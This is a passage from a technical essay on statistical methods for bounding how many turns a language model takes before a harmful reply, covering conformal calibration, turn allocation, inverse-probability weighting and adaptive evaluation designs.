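where n is the number of calibration prompts, including those that did not run. The calibrated level is the largest τ at which this estimate, and the estimate at every lower level, is at most 0.1. For a new prompt the bound is the model's predicted quantile at the calibrated level, again capped at M. Computing it takes one call to the prediction model and no replies from the language model under test.

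### Dividing the turns

It remains to choose the continuation probabilities. If p is the probability that the event on a given prompt comes before the predicted quantile, the variance of the estimated miscoverage, for a given set of prompts, is

(1/n²) × the sum over prompts of (p/π − p²).

Davidov and colleagues simplify this by assuming that p is the same for every prompt. The variance then depends on the allocation only through the average weight, the mean of 1/π. The evaluator therefore minimizes this mean while keeping the expected number of turns, the sum of fπ, at or below B and each π at or below 1.

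Attaching a multiplier λ to the budget constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π to zero gives

−1/(nπ²) + λf = 0, and therefore π = 1/√(nλf).

The continuation probability π is proportional to 1/√f, capped at 1. A small increase in π lowers the weight 1/π at a rate of 1/π² and adds turns at a rate of f, so the improvement per added turn is 1/(fπ²). The budget is used well when this ratio is equal for all prompts that are not already certain to run. A prompt whose run is four times as long gets half the continuation probability.

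For example, four prompts might have run lengths of 4, 16, 36 and 100 turns, with a budget of 44 turns. Running all of them would take 156 turns. The square roots of the run lengths are 2, 4, 6 and 10, which add up to 22, so the constant of proportionality is 44/22 = 2 and the probabilities are 2/2, 2/4, 2/6 and 2/10. The table compares these with Basic, a baseline used by Davidov and colleagues that allots each prompt the same expected number of turns, 44/4 = 11, unless the prompt needs fewer.

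| Run length f | π, square-root rule | Weight | Expected turns | π, equal-cost rule | Weight | Expected turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.688 | 1.45 | 11 |
| 36 | 0.333 | 3 | 12 | 0.306 | 3.27 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | 0.11 | 9.09 | 11 |
| Mean weight or total turns | | 2.75 | 44 | | 3.70 | 37 |

The equal-cost rule leaves 7 turns unallocated because the shortest run cannot use its full share and the rule does not reassign the remainder. It also gives the longest run a weight of 9.09, compared with 5 under the square-root rule.

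With a budget of 64 turns, the cut-off at 1 takes effect. The constant would be 64/22, or 2.91, which would give the shortest prompt a probability of 1.45. The evaluator sets that probability to 1, which uses 4 turns, and divides the remaining 60 among the other three prompts. The new constant is 60/(4 + 6 + 10) = 3, and their probabilities are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.3. For thousands of prompts, Davidov and colleagues find λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that must contain it.

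Suppose there are 250 prompts of each length and a budget of 11,000 turns, which keeps the probabilities in the table. About 508 of the 1,000 conversations run. Suppose also that at some level τ the event comes before the predicted quantile in 20, 12, 9 and 6 of them, from the shortest group to the longest. The weighted count is 20 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 9 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 101, so the estimated miscoverage is 10.1% and the level just fails. At a slightly lower level the predicted quantiles are shorter, and perhaps one conversation in the second group no longer counts. The total then drops to 99 and that level passes. Without weights, the evaluator would have found 47 events in 508 conversations, or 9.3%, and wrongly accepted the higher level.

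If the true miscoverage is 10% for every prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1.6 percentage points under the square-root rule and 1.9 points under the equal-cost rule. Running every conversation to its full length would reduce it to 0.95 points but would take 39,000 turns. The square-root rule therefore improves precision, but not nearly enough to make up for the missing turns. The allotted total also matches the budget only on average, with a standard deviation here of about 700 turns, or 6% of the budget.

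### What the cap does

The cap M bounds the weights. When every run length is at most M, every continuation probability is at least B/(nM) or 1, whichever is smaller. Because of this *probability floor*, the largest weight, which Davidov and colleagues call γ, is at most nM/B when that ratio is above 1. The evaluator can therefore choose the largest acceptable weight first and then set M = γB/n.

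With 20 turns per prompt on average and a largest weight of 10, M is 200. If every prompt reaches the cap, each has a one-in-ten chance of a 200-turn run, which is the starting design suggested earlier. No prompt can receive a bound above 200, even if its true 0.1-quantile is 10,536. Doubling the longest possible bound without increasing the weights requires doubling the budget.

The cap also undermines the assumption that p is the same for every prompt. A prompt with a hazard of 0.00001 has only a 0.2% chance of an event within 200 turns, so it contributes far less to the variance than the square-root rule implies. In the thousand-prompt example, with perfect predictions, a prior level of 0.2 and M = 200, each of the ten risky prompts gets a 41% chance of a 12-turn run. Each of the 990 safer prompts gets a 10% chance of a 200-turn run, and together they take over 99% of the 20,000 turns.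 The expected number of conversations with an event is about 1.1, compared with 3.5 for the even split, so this design is a poor choice for an evaluator who wants to find failures.

According to the variance formula, the best π is proportional to √(p/f) when p differs between prompts, which would move turns away from prompts that are very unlikely to fail. However, this rule relies much more on the prediction model than the rule that ignores p. If the model gives a risky prompt a low p, that prompt will rarely run, and any event it produces will have a huge weight. Ignoring p is therefore safer when the model is poor, although it is less efficient when the model is good.

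### How strong the guarantee is

The coverage theorem has the form that statisticians call "probably approximately correct". An unlucky calibration set can produce bounds that are too long, so the theorem allows a probability δ of bad luck and makes a promise about all the other cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage for new prompts is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ)),

where α is the target miscoverage, here 0.1. The calibration prompts and the new prompts must be independent draws from the same source, the predicted quantiles must rise continuously with τ, and the evaluator must draw the runs independently. It does not matter which language model or judge the evaluator uses, or how good the predictions are.

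The last term of the formula can be large. With δ = 0.05 and a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is:

| Calibration prompts | Largest weight 2 | Largest weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 11.6% |
| 20,000 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 89.4% | 87.5% |

With 20,000 prompts and a largest weight of 10, the guarantee is 17.5 points below the target, and with only 1,000 prompts it is almost useless.

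Actual coverage should be much closer to 90% than the theorem guarantees. If all 20,000 prompts had a weight of 10 and a true miscoverage of 10%, the standard deviation of the estimated miscoverage would be 0.7 points, and coverage would fall short by more than about 1.2 points one time in twenty. The theorem's guarantee is so much weaker because its proof treats every prompt as though it had the largest weight and ignores that only about one prompt in ten is miscovered.

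The constants are also loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of quantities with a limited range, gives a tighter result when applied first to the runs and then to the prompts. The last term becomes √((γ² + 1)/(2n) × ln(1/δ)), which halves the shortfall in the 20,000-prompt case to 8.7 points. With 1,000 prompts, the guaranteed coverage rises to 51%, which is still of little use.

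Davidov and colleagues describe their guarantee as tighter than the one in Gui and colleagues, which has an additional term for errors in the estimated weights. When the weights are exact, that term is zero, and the older guarantee gives a shortfall of 16.5 points in the same case, slightly better than the new one's 17.5. The new theorem's main advance is that it allows each continuation probability to depend on the whole set of calibration prompts. The square-root rule needs this because adding one long prompt changes every prompt's share of the budget.

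An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage of 90% can set a higher target to offset the shortfall. With 20,000 prompts and a largest weight of 2, the shortfall is 4.4 percentage points, so a target miscoverage of 5.6% is enough. If the predictions are accurate and the cap doesn't interfere, this shortens the bounds to a little over half their original length. With a largest weight of 10, the shortfall exceeds 10 points, so no target is high enough to guarantee 90%.

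The theorem depends on the largest weight, which is smallest when every prompt has the same continuation probability. In the four-prompt example, that probability would be 44/156, or 0.28, and every weight would be 3.55. The square-root rule gives a lower mean weight, 2.75, but a largest weight of 5. The square-root rule is probably still the better choice, since the variance describes what will happen more accurately than the theorem does, but an evaluator who intends to quote the theorem may prefer equal probabilities.

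### Tests with known probabilities

Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 synthetic prompts whose true hazards they knew. Nine-tenths had hazards between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the rest between 0.000001 and 0.00001. Each "prompt" was a list of ten numbers that gave noisy information about its hazard. They trained the model on 45,000 prompts with 500 simulated replies each, calibrated on another 45,000 and tested on the remaining 10,000. They repeated the calibration 20 times, with average budgets ranging from 10 to 1,200 turns per prompt in one version of the experiment. For the methods that cap the weights, they set the cap at 10.

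The experiments compared the full method, *Optimized*, with four alternatives. *Uncalibrated* uses the model's predicted 0.1-quantile without calibration. *Naive* draws a censoring time for each prompt from the same geometric distribution. *Basic* uses the equal-cost rule without a cap, and *Trimmed* adds a cap.

| Method | Small budgets | Larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | Misses the 90% target | The same, since it uses no calibration budget |
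| Naive | Coverage far below 90% | Coverage above 90% |
| Basic | Misses the 90% target | Around 90%, but varies widely between runs |
| Trimmed | Close to 90% | Close to 90% |
| Optimized | Close to 90% | Close to 90%, with the least variation |

Naive is unstable because it gives a few conversations very large weights. With an average of 20 turns per prompt, a conversation has a 5% chance of ending at each turn, so it reaches turn 200 with probability 0.95^199, or about 0.00004. The few that reach it have weights of around 27,000. The original version was so unstable that Davidov and colleagues limited the quantile levels it could choose from, to make the comparison fair to it.

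"Close to 90%" cannot be quite right for the smallest budget. With 10 turns per prompt and a largest weight of 10, the cap is 100 turns. Given the hazards in this data set, even a bound of 100 turns for every prompt would be correct about 97% of the time, so the capped methods must have been more conservative than the target requires.

The bounds from Optimized grew with the budget and became about as long as those from a calibration with an unlimited budget. They also became comparable with the true quantiles, which no method can know in practice. The clearest evidence for the square-root rule comes from an experiment that varied the largest weight at a fixed budget of 1,000 turns per prompt. Larger weights allowed longer bounds but made coverage more variable. Coverage varied about as much for Optimized with a largest weight of 100 as for Trimmed with a largest weight of 10, but the bounds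 from Optimized were much longer. Both methods have a cap, so the difference must come from how they divide the turns.

### Tests with a language model

In the second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B completed the sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and a Detoxify toxicity score above 0.5 counted as an event. About 19,900 prompts were available for calibration and as many for testing. To measure coverage, Davidov and colleagues generated as many replies to each test prompt as its bound specified, up to 2,400. They ran each calibration five times. They set the largest weight to 2, for which the theorem guarantees about 85.6% coverage.

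Coverage for Optimized stayed near 90% at every budget, with little variation. Naive was invalid and erratic at small budgets. The uncalibrated model was conservative this time, with coverage above 90% and bounds shorter than necessary. As the budget grew, the bounds from Optimized became longer than the uncalibrated ones and eventually matched those from Naive.

The results support the method as a whole but provide little evidence about the square-root rule. Davidov and colleagues did not report Basic or Trimmed on this data, so the gain over Naive could come mostly from the cap. That seems likely, because with a largest weight of 2 every weight lies between 1 and 2, and no rule for dividing the turns can change the average much. All five runs also used the same split of the prompts, so the small variation between them reflects the random draws and replies and does not show how much the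 result would change with different calibration prompts.

The allocation matters when turns are scarce, but optimizing it may not save anything when the budget is large. With 1,200 turns per prompt, Optimized and Naive gave bounds of about the same length, but the Optimized calibration took 1.8 hours on four graphics processors and Naive took 0.9. The software for Naive skipped any conversation whose random censoring time was too short to be useful, so Naive generated far fewer replies than its nominal budget allowed.

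B covers only the calibration. Training the prediction model took 500 replies for each of about 49,700 prompts, about 25 million in total. At the smallest calibration budget, 10 turns per prompt, calibration used less than 1% as many replies as training. An evaluator with 20,000 turns in total could generate 500 replies for each of only 40 training prompts, with no turns left for calibration.

An evaluator who sets the allocation before the run starts needs predictions from elsewhere, such as a classifier already trained on another language model. The theorem permits this as long as the calibration prompts were not used in the training. A poor classifier will give bounds that hardly distinguish risky prompts from safe ones, but on average over new prompts, those bounds will still be about as reliable as a good classifier's. Coverage can be much lower for particular groups of prompts, and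 all of these figures assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. The checks on a finished result need to address both problems.

### Why the prompt may guide the budget but the replies may not

The weights are correct only if the decision to run a conversation is independent of T given the prompt, an assumption called *conditionally independent censoring*. In a medical study, this assumption can fail without anyone noticing, for example if patients who feel worse drop out. Here the evaluator makes it true by computing π from the prompts and drawing the runs at random before seeing any replies.

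Suppose that 100 calibration prompts would produce ten early events if all of them ran, and that the evaluator plans to run 60 at random and give each a weight of 1/0.6. To save money, a filter ends most conversations that look suspicious after the first reply. Fifty look suspicious, and the filter lets one in five of them continue, along with all 50 of the others, which makes 60 full conversations as planned. But if nine of the ten early events would have come from the suspicious half, the evaluator sees only 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 of them on average. The weighted estimate is then 2.8/0.6, or 4.7 events instead of ten, and the resulting bounds are too long. If the filter instead kept all the suspicious conversations and one in five of the others, the estimate would be 15.3 and the bounds would be too short.

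The evaluator can use replies in two ways without biasing the estimate. The evaluator can end a conversation at its first event, because T is then known and C was already drawn. The evaluator can also use the replies to training prompts freely when setting the allocation, because they come from different prompts and provide no information about how a particular calibration conversation will turn out beyond what its prompt provides.

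The independence assumptions rule out some settings. If an attacker learns from one conversation and uses the lesson in the next, the conversations are no longer independent draws, and Davidov and colleagues name jailbreak attacks as a case where the method may fail. They also warn that ordinary users' prompts can change over time, which would leave the bounds calibrated for prompts that people no longer send. Within a single conversation, unless the design computes the probability of continuing from the replies so far, an evaluator cannot extend the run past its planned length because the model begins to waver at turn 10, or cut it short after 50 flat refusals.

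## What adapting to earlier replies does to the statistics

The design of Davidov and colleagues does not allow an evaluator to react to replies. An evaluator can still do so by computing each continuation probability from the replies so far and using it to weight the results. Without that weighting, ordinary averages are too high or too low.

### Small cases with exact answers

Suppose each reply to a prompt has a 0.5 probability of containing the event. The evaluator samples one reply, samples a second only if the first contained the event, and reports the share of replies with the event. Half the time the first reply has no event and the share is 0. A quarter of the time both replies have it and the share is 1. In the remaining quarter the share is 0.5. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, well below the true 0.5, because the evaluator samples again only when the second reply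 can lower the share and never when it could raise it.

Stopping after an event has the opposite effect. If the evaluator samples until the first event and reports 1/T as the rate, the average report under a constant hazard p is

−p ln p / (1 − p),

which is 0.0465 at p = 0.01, more than four times the true rate. One conversation in a hundred has its event on turn 1 and reports a rate of 1. These conversations alone contribute 0.01 to the average, so everything that the other 99 contribute is excess. The evaluator can remove the bias by continuing to the second event, on turn N, and reporting 1/(N − 1). The second event falls on turn N with probability (N − 1)p²(1 − p)^(N−2), so the factor N − 1 cancels and the rest adds up to p.

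The same data can produce both kinds of error. In the thousand-prompt example, the ten risky prompts have a hazard of 0.02. Suppose the evaluator samples 20 replies from each prompt, then 150 more from any prompt that produced an event, without stopping at later events. This takes about 20,500 turns on average. The true event rate, averaged over prompts, is 2.1 per 10,000 replies. Dividing all events by all replies gives about 6.9 per 10,000, because the risky prompts supply most of the extra replies. Calculating the share of replies with events for each prompt and then averaging those shares gives about 0.8 per 10,000, because two-thirds of the risky prompts produce no events in their first 20 replies and so have a share of zero. The average reported share for a risky prompt is 0.8% instead of 2%.

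### Rules that follow success understate every rate

The low average for each prompt is an instance of a general result. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that when a rule repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample next, every option's sample average is too low in expectation, or at best correct, if the rule meets two conditions. First, raising an option's average so far, with everything else unchanged, must never stop the rule from choosing that option. Second, when the rule passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. With only two options, the first condition is enough. An option's average is unbiased only if the number of times the rule samples it does not depend on its own results.

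Common bandit rules meet these conditions, including the greedy rule, which always samples the option with the best average so far. In one of the paper's exact examples, two options get one draw each and the third draw goes to the better one, with ties going to option 1. If the options succeed with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the bias in option 1's average is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. With μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 1, option 1 gets the extra draw only after a success, and its expected average is again 0.375.

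The bias can persist in long runs. In simulations with two normally distributed options, with means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1, the greedy rule had a bias of −0.29 after 8 draws and −0.2 after 1,000, because it may never return to an option that started badly. Rules that keep sampling neglected options did better in long runs. In a safety evaluation, an evaluator who samples more from the prompts or attacks that have already produced failures will tend to understate the failure rate of each one. But the theorem concerns an option chosen in advance. If the evaluator reports whichever prompt has the highest observed rate, that rate is likely to be too high, because the prompt ranked first partly by luck.

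Nie and colleagues compared three corrections. Taking two samples each time, one to guide the rule and one to estimate the mean, removes the bias but leaves only half the data for the estimate. Its mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than with no correction in runs of 8 to 40 draws, but 5% to 10% lower with the greedy rule and 1,000 draws. A likelihood method that models the selection rule cut the error by 1% to 60% in the short runs and by about 99% in the long ones, but the evaluator has to know the rule exactly and add random noise to its choices. Weighting each sample by one over its selection probability also removed the bias, but it multiplied the mean squared error by 2.4 to 4 in the short runs. This last result shows the risk of very small probabilities. The rule in that test explored at random only 10% of the time, so with five options, an option the rule didn't currently favour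 had a 2% chance of selection and a weight of 50. Weighting can work much better if the evaluator chooses the probabilities with the weights in mind.

### Continuing after a risky reply

Suppose 1,000 conversations have each run for one turn without an event. A classifier flags 100 of them as risky based on the replies. On turn 2, each flagged conversation has an event probability of 0.2, and each of the other 900 has a probability of 0.001. The true event rate on turn 2 is therefore (20 + 0.9)/1,000, or 2.09%.

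The evaluator continues every flagged conversation and each of the others with probability 0.1. On average this gives:

| Group | Conversations | Continued | Events seen | Weight | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 20.09 | | 20.9 |

The raw rate among the continued conversations is 20.09/190, or 10.6%, which is five times too high. Dividing the weighted events by the 1,000 conversations that started gives 2.09%.

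The design is also efficient. Each conversation contributes its weight if the evaluator sees an event and 0 otherwise. The mean square of this contribution is 0.02 × 1² + 0.00009 × 10² = 0.029, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.0286. If the evaluator ignored the flag and continued every conversation with probability 0.19, it would run the same number of second turns on average, but the variance would be 0.110. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points with the flag and 1.05 without it. Running turn 2 for every conversation would reduce the variance only to 0.0205 and require more than five times as many second turns.

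A flag that doesn't predict the event increases the variance of the estimate. If both groups had an event rate of 2.09%, the weighted estimate would still be right on average, but its variance would be 0.190, compared with 0.110 for equal probabilities. The benefit comes from using low probabilities only where events are rare. Choosing the best probabilities is part of the turn-by-turn designs.

### Why the weights are correct

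When a conversation passes through several random decisions, its weight is one divided by the product of the continuation probabilities. If a conversation had probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for its first three turns, it had a one-in-ten chance of reaching turn 3, and an event there counts as ten. The estimated share of conversations with an event by turn H is

F̂(H) = (1/n) × the sum of 1/(π₁ × π₂ × … × π_T) over conversations with an observed event at T ≤ H,

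where n is the number of conversations that started and π_k is the continuation probability for turn k.

The proof that this is unbiased treats the full text of each conversation as if it already existed, including the turns that the evaluator will never run. Before turn k, the design computes π_k from the text up to turn k − 1 and continues the conversation with that probability. The conversation's weight, M, starts at 1. It is multiplied by 1/π_k if the conversation continues and by 0 if it stops, so the average factor is π_k × 1/π_k = 1. M therefore averages 1 at every turn for any text. This includes the texts in which the first event comes at turn t, so the average weighted count of first events at turn t is exactly P(T = t). Summing over the turns up to H gives P(T ≤ H).

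The proof does not require C to be independent of T given the prompt. In the example they are dependent, because a flagged first reply makes both a longer run and an event more likely. Instead of conditionally independent censoring, the proof uses a weaker assumption at each turn, called sequential ignorability: given the prompt and everything observed so far, the decision to continue must be independent of all later replies. Making that decision by a random draw satisfies the assumption by construction. The probability of continuing can also depend on what has happened in other conversations, because the average factor is still 1.

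Medical statisticians have long used such weights for patients who drop out as their condition changes. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026), a paper on predicting event times for patients who have survived to a given date, traces the approach to Robins and Rotnitzky (1992).

The plain Kaplan–Meier estimate fails here because it treats the conversations still running as representative of those that stopped. In the example, 190 conversations start turn 2 and about 20 have an event, so the estimated event share is 10.6%, the same as the raw rate. This counts each continued conversation as 5.3 conversations, although a flagged one should count only as itself. If the evaluator had instead continued all the unflagged conversations and one in ten of the flagged ones, the estimate would have been 2.9/910, or 0.32%. Running more conversations would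 not correct either estimate. The evaluator can correct the Kaplan–Meier estimate by giving each flagged conversation a weight of 1 and each unflagged one a weight of 10, in both the number at risk and the number of events. The number at risk becomes 100 × 1 + 90 × 10 = 1,000 and the number of events becomes 20.9, which gives the correct share of 2.09%.

### The conditions and what breaks without them

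Weighting works only if the evaluator randomises, records the probabilities used, fixes each probability before the next reply, keeps the probabilities from falling below a minimum, and stops the evaluation by a rule that doesn't depend on the results. The next table shows how four breaches of these conditions would affect the example, where the true rate is 2.09%.

| Breach | Average estimate | Variance per conversation |
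|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09% | 0.0286 |
| Unflagged conversations never continue | 2.00% | 0.0196 |
| The log records 0.19 for every conversation | 10.6% | 0.545 |
| Unflagged conversations that are about to produce an event always continue, but the log says 0.1 | 2.90% | 0.109 |
| Unflagged conversations continue with probability 0.01 | 2.09% | 0.110 |

Without randomisation, the estimate covers only the conversations that had some chance of continuing. The omission matters little here because the unflagged conversations have an event probability of only 0.001. If it were 0.02, the true rate would be 3.8%, but the estimate would still be 2.00%. The variance would be as low as before, so a narrow interval would not reveal the error. Picking interesting conversations by hand causes the same problem, because the others' chances of being picked are unknown.

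Evaluators change classifiers and thresholds during a run. If they recompute the probabilities afterwards with the current classifier, the weights will not match the probabilities used in the draws. The log should therefore record the probability used for each draw, the result and the turn at which the draw took place.

The timing of selection matters most when software generates replies in batches. Suppose it generates turn 2 for every conversation, and an evaluator looks at the text before deciding which unflagged conversations to keep. If the evaluator tends to keep the alarming ones, the recorded probability of 0.1 is wrong. If the evaluator keeps every unflagged conversation containing the event, each counts ten times instead of once, and the estimate rises to 2.90%. The evaluator can still use the text of turn 2 to decide which replies go to an expensive human judge if, before seeing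 the verdict, they calculate a new probability from that text, draw at random and multiply the weight by the inverse of that probability.

Lowering the unflagged probability from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the estimate unbiased and saves 81 turns per 1,000 conversations, but it nearly quadruples the variance and cancels the benefit of the flag. The higher variance is also hard to detect, because only nine unflagged conversations continue and in 99% of runs none of them has an event. Those runs give an estimate of about 2.0% and a standard error that looks small. In the other 1%, a single event adds ten percentage points to the estimate. The floor should apply to the product of the probabilities across turns, because small reductions accumulate. With a continuation probability of 0.9 on every turn, a conversation has a 0.5% chance of reaching turn 50, and those that reach it get a weight of 194.

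The last condition concerns when the whole evaluation ends. Individual conversations may stop because of their replies, as long as the weights account for it. But if the evaluator computes an ordinary 95% interval after each batch and ends the evaluation as soon as the interval excludes some threshold, the error rate rises above 5%. If the true value equals the threshold, the evaluator wrongly excludes it about 14% of the time with five equally spaced checks and about 25% of the time with 20.

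### When the money runs out midway

Stopping at a budget limit makes the stopping point depend on the results, because conversations without the event take more turns. How much this matters depends on the order in which the work is done.

Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 conversations side by side, planning 50 turns each, and the budget runs out after turn 30. With a hazard of 0.001 per turn, about 30 conversations have had an event and the other 970 are unfinished. Dropping the unfinished ones would leave an event rate of 100%. But every conversation has either had an event or reached turn 30, so the evaluator can report that about 3% had an event by turn 30 and acknowledge that there is no data on turns 31 to 50.

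If the evaluator runs conversations one at a time in random order, dropping the one left unfinished when the budget runs out gives a share of conversations with the event that is correct on average. Suppose half of all conversations have an event on turn 1, the rest end without one after turn 2, and the budget is two turns. If the first conversation has no event, it uses the whole budget and the share is 0. If it has one, the second conversation gets a single turn. Either the second also has an event or the evaluator drops it as unfinished, and in both cases the share is 1. The average is therefore the correct 0.5. If the evaluator instead exceeds the budget to finish the last conversation, the share is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 1/4, so the average falls to 0.375. It falls because the conversation in progress when the budget runs out is more likely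 to be a long one, and so more likely to be event-free.

Dropping the unfinished conversation works because shuffling the completed ones would not change whether they fit the budget. Each completed conversation is therefore as likely to have an event as the first, and the first always finishes if the budget covers one full conversation. The argument also holds for weighted contributions, but it requires independent conversations and a continuation rule that stays the same throughout the run. It fails if the evaluator changes that rule in response to earlier conversations.

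It is usually better to lower the continuation probabilities before the budget runs out. Suppose 800 conversations are still running, each needs another 20 turns, and only 2,000 turns remain. The evaluator can draw exactly 100 conversations at random, run those to the end and multiply their weights by eight. The estimate for the full horizon remains unbiased, though less precise.

### Adding a prediction

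An evaluator who can predict the outcome of a conversation can often reduce the variance without adding bias. Let Y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, let f be a prediction of Y made before the draw, and let R be 1 if the evaluator observes the outcome. Each conversation then contributes

f + (Y − f) × R/π.

Because R/π averages 1, the two terms containing f cancel on average, even if the prediction is poor. Zrnic and Candès built their method of active statistical inference (2024) on this estimator. The method goes through the cases in a fixed order, and the probability that it labels a case rises with the model's uncertainty about that case. Maor Lotan and colleagues use the same type of correction to adjust predictive bounds from one task to the next.

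In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) choose each benchmark question from the whole pool instead of following a fixed order. A statistical model fitted to earlier language models' answers predicts which questions the new language model will get right, and the evaluator updates the predictions after every answer. The probability of choosing each question depends only on past answers and never falls below a floor. Each round gives an unbiased estimate of the new model's accuracy by adding a weighted correction from the question just answered to the average prediction over the whole pool. The final estimate is the average of the rounds' estimates.

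The tests of the method covered about 2,200 language models and two collections of roughly 12,000 and 9,500 questions. With complete records of the earlier models' answers, the method was as precise as uniform sampling that used four to five times as many questions. It also had 1.8 to 2.4 times the effective sample size of the strongest alternative, and its 95% intervals covered the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. With only 0.1% of the earlier answers available, the advantage was small.

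The comparison with uniform sampling probably overstates the gain. The paper's uniform estimate divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions rather than the number drawn. For a model with 50% accuracy, this gives the estimate twice the variance of the ordinary sample share, which is the fraction of drawn questions answered correctly. The comparison with the strongest alternative is more informative.

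Predictions help much less with rare events. For a conversation with event probability m, even a perfect estimate of m only reduces the variance from m/π − m² to m(1 − m)/π. With π = 0.1 and m = 0.9, as for an easy benchmark question, the variance falls from 8.19 to 0.9. With the same π and m = 0.001, it falls by less than 0.1%. In the flagged example, using the correct predictions of 0.2 and 0.001 would leave the variance at 0.0286. The evaluator has already benefited from the flag in choosing which conversations to continue, and knowing that an event is unlikely does not help find the few that occur.

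### Intervals after an adaptive run

An estimate can be right on average and still come with an interval that is too narrow. The usual interval assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which takes a fair number of events and no dominant weights. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, extended the question-choosing method so that it never selects the same case twice, and tested it on eight data sets. One contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the nominal 95% intervals had these coverages:

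| How the method chose transactions to label | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Uniformly at random, with or without predictions in the estimate | 92.1% |
| Active inference in a fixed order | 82.0% |
| Pro-active inference | 64.6% |
| Prediction-powered active testing, a related method | 63.4% |

The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the adaptive methods could easily miss them. In the fixed-order method, the lowest possible labelling probability was 1.25%, half the uniform rate. A fraud found at that probability has a weight of 80 and raises the estimated fraud rate by about 0.056 percentage points, compared with a true rate of 0.157%. A run that finds none of these frauds tends to give an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small. The researchers suspect this is why the intervals failed. All of these methods had the minimum labelling probability and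 the recorded probabilities that the theory requires, so meeting those conditions does not make an interval trustworthy when events are few. Checking the weights after a run can reveal some unreliable intervals, but not a group of events that was never sampled.

When the continuation probabilities depend on early luck, two runs of the same design may also end up with very different precision, and the estimate may not be normally distributed even after many observations. As a remedy, Hadad and colleagues proposed in 2021 to multiply each observation's contribution by an additional factor that depends only on earlier data, so that periods with tiny probabilities count for less. Dividing by the sum of the factors puts the estimate back on the right scale. Flagged and unflagged conversations in a batch should get the same factor, because giving unflagged ones a smaller factor would undo the weighting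 that made the estimate correct.

Intervals that do not rely on the normal approximation can be too wide to be useful. Wu and colleagues apply a standard inequality to their benchmark method with 1,200 questions and a largest weight of 20. The half-width of the 95% interval is 20 × √(2 ln(40)/1,200), or 1.57, even though accuracy must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the half-width to 0.05 would take about 1.2 million questions. Wu and colleagues note that sharper bounds may be possible, since this one does not account for how rarely the largest weights occur.

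An evaluator who wants to check the results continuously can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with a stated probability. Howard and colleagues developed such sequences for a wide range of data in 2021. Because the guarantee covers every sample size at once, the evaluator may stop whenever the results look clear enough. The price is width. For independent, normally distributed observations with a known variance, one common 95% sequence has a half-width, in standard errors, of

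√((1 + r) × ln((1 + r)/(0.0025r))), with r = m/n,

where n is the number of observations so far and m is a constant that the evaluator sets beforehand. With m = 120, the half-width is 3.8 standard errors after 100 observations, 3.0 after 1,000 and 3.2 after 10,000, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary interval's width at 1,000 observations would take about 2.4 times as many. Ten looks planned in advance are cheaper. Giving each a 0.5% chance of error requires 2.81 standard errors, which is 43% wider than one look. Neither adjustment repairs a normal approximation that fails because the run has seen three events.

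Adaptive methods can also help compare two models when some conversations stop early. *Adaptive Experimentation for Censored Survival Outcomes* (Wang, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) considers a clinical trial in which patients arrive one after another, and each patient's probability of receiving the treatment depends on earlier patients' results. The best probability of assigning a patient to each arm is proportional to the square root of an uncertainty measure for that arm, which grows when outcomes vary more and when more patients are lost before their event (censored). In simulations with 2,000 patients, the adaptive design's mean squared error was about 1.05 times that of an ideal design that knew all the hazards, compared with 1.20 to 1.25 times for an adaptive rule that ignored censoring and 1.35 times for equal randomisation.

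This design adapts only between patients. Within each patient's follow-up, Wang and colleagues still assume that censoring is independent of the event time given the patient's characteristics and treatment. An evaluator could use the design to decide which model receives the next prompt, but it does not justify cutting a conversation short because of its replies. Wang and colleagues also derive confidence sequences for the difference between the two arms, so an evaluator could stop the comparison early. They are valid only in large samples, and when the event is rare, the number of events is a better guide to sample size than the number of conversations.

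## Deciding turn by turn which conversations to continue

The continuation probabilities can depend on any earlier reply, and the weighted estimate will still be right on average if the evaluator records those probabilities. The evaluator still has to choose good ones. After each reply, some conversations look close to an event and others look safe, and the remaining budget is only enough to continue some of the conversations.

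Feldman and Romano (2026) propose Dynamic Allocation via PRojected Optimization (DAPRO) in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* to decide turn by turn which conversations to continue. Both had worked on the static design of Davidov and colleagues, which sets every run length before the first reply. They claim three advances. DAPRO does not require conditionally independent censoring, so the decision to stop can depend on the replies. Its coverage guarantee weakens with the square root of the mean weight, whereas the static design's weakens in proportion to the largest weight. It also gives low-variance estimates of event rates across a population of prompts. They report experiments on agent tasks, jailbreaks, toxic replies and retrieval errors.

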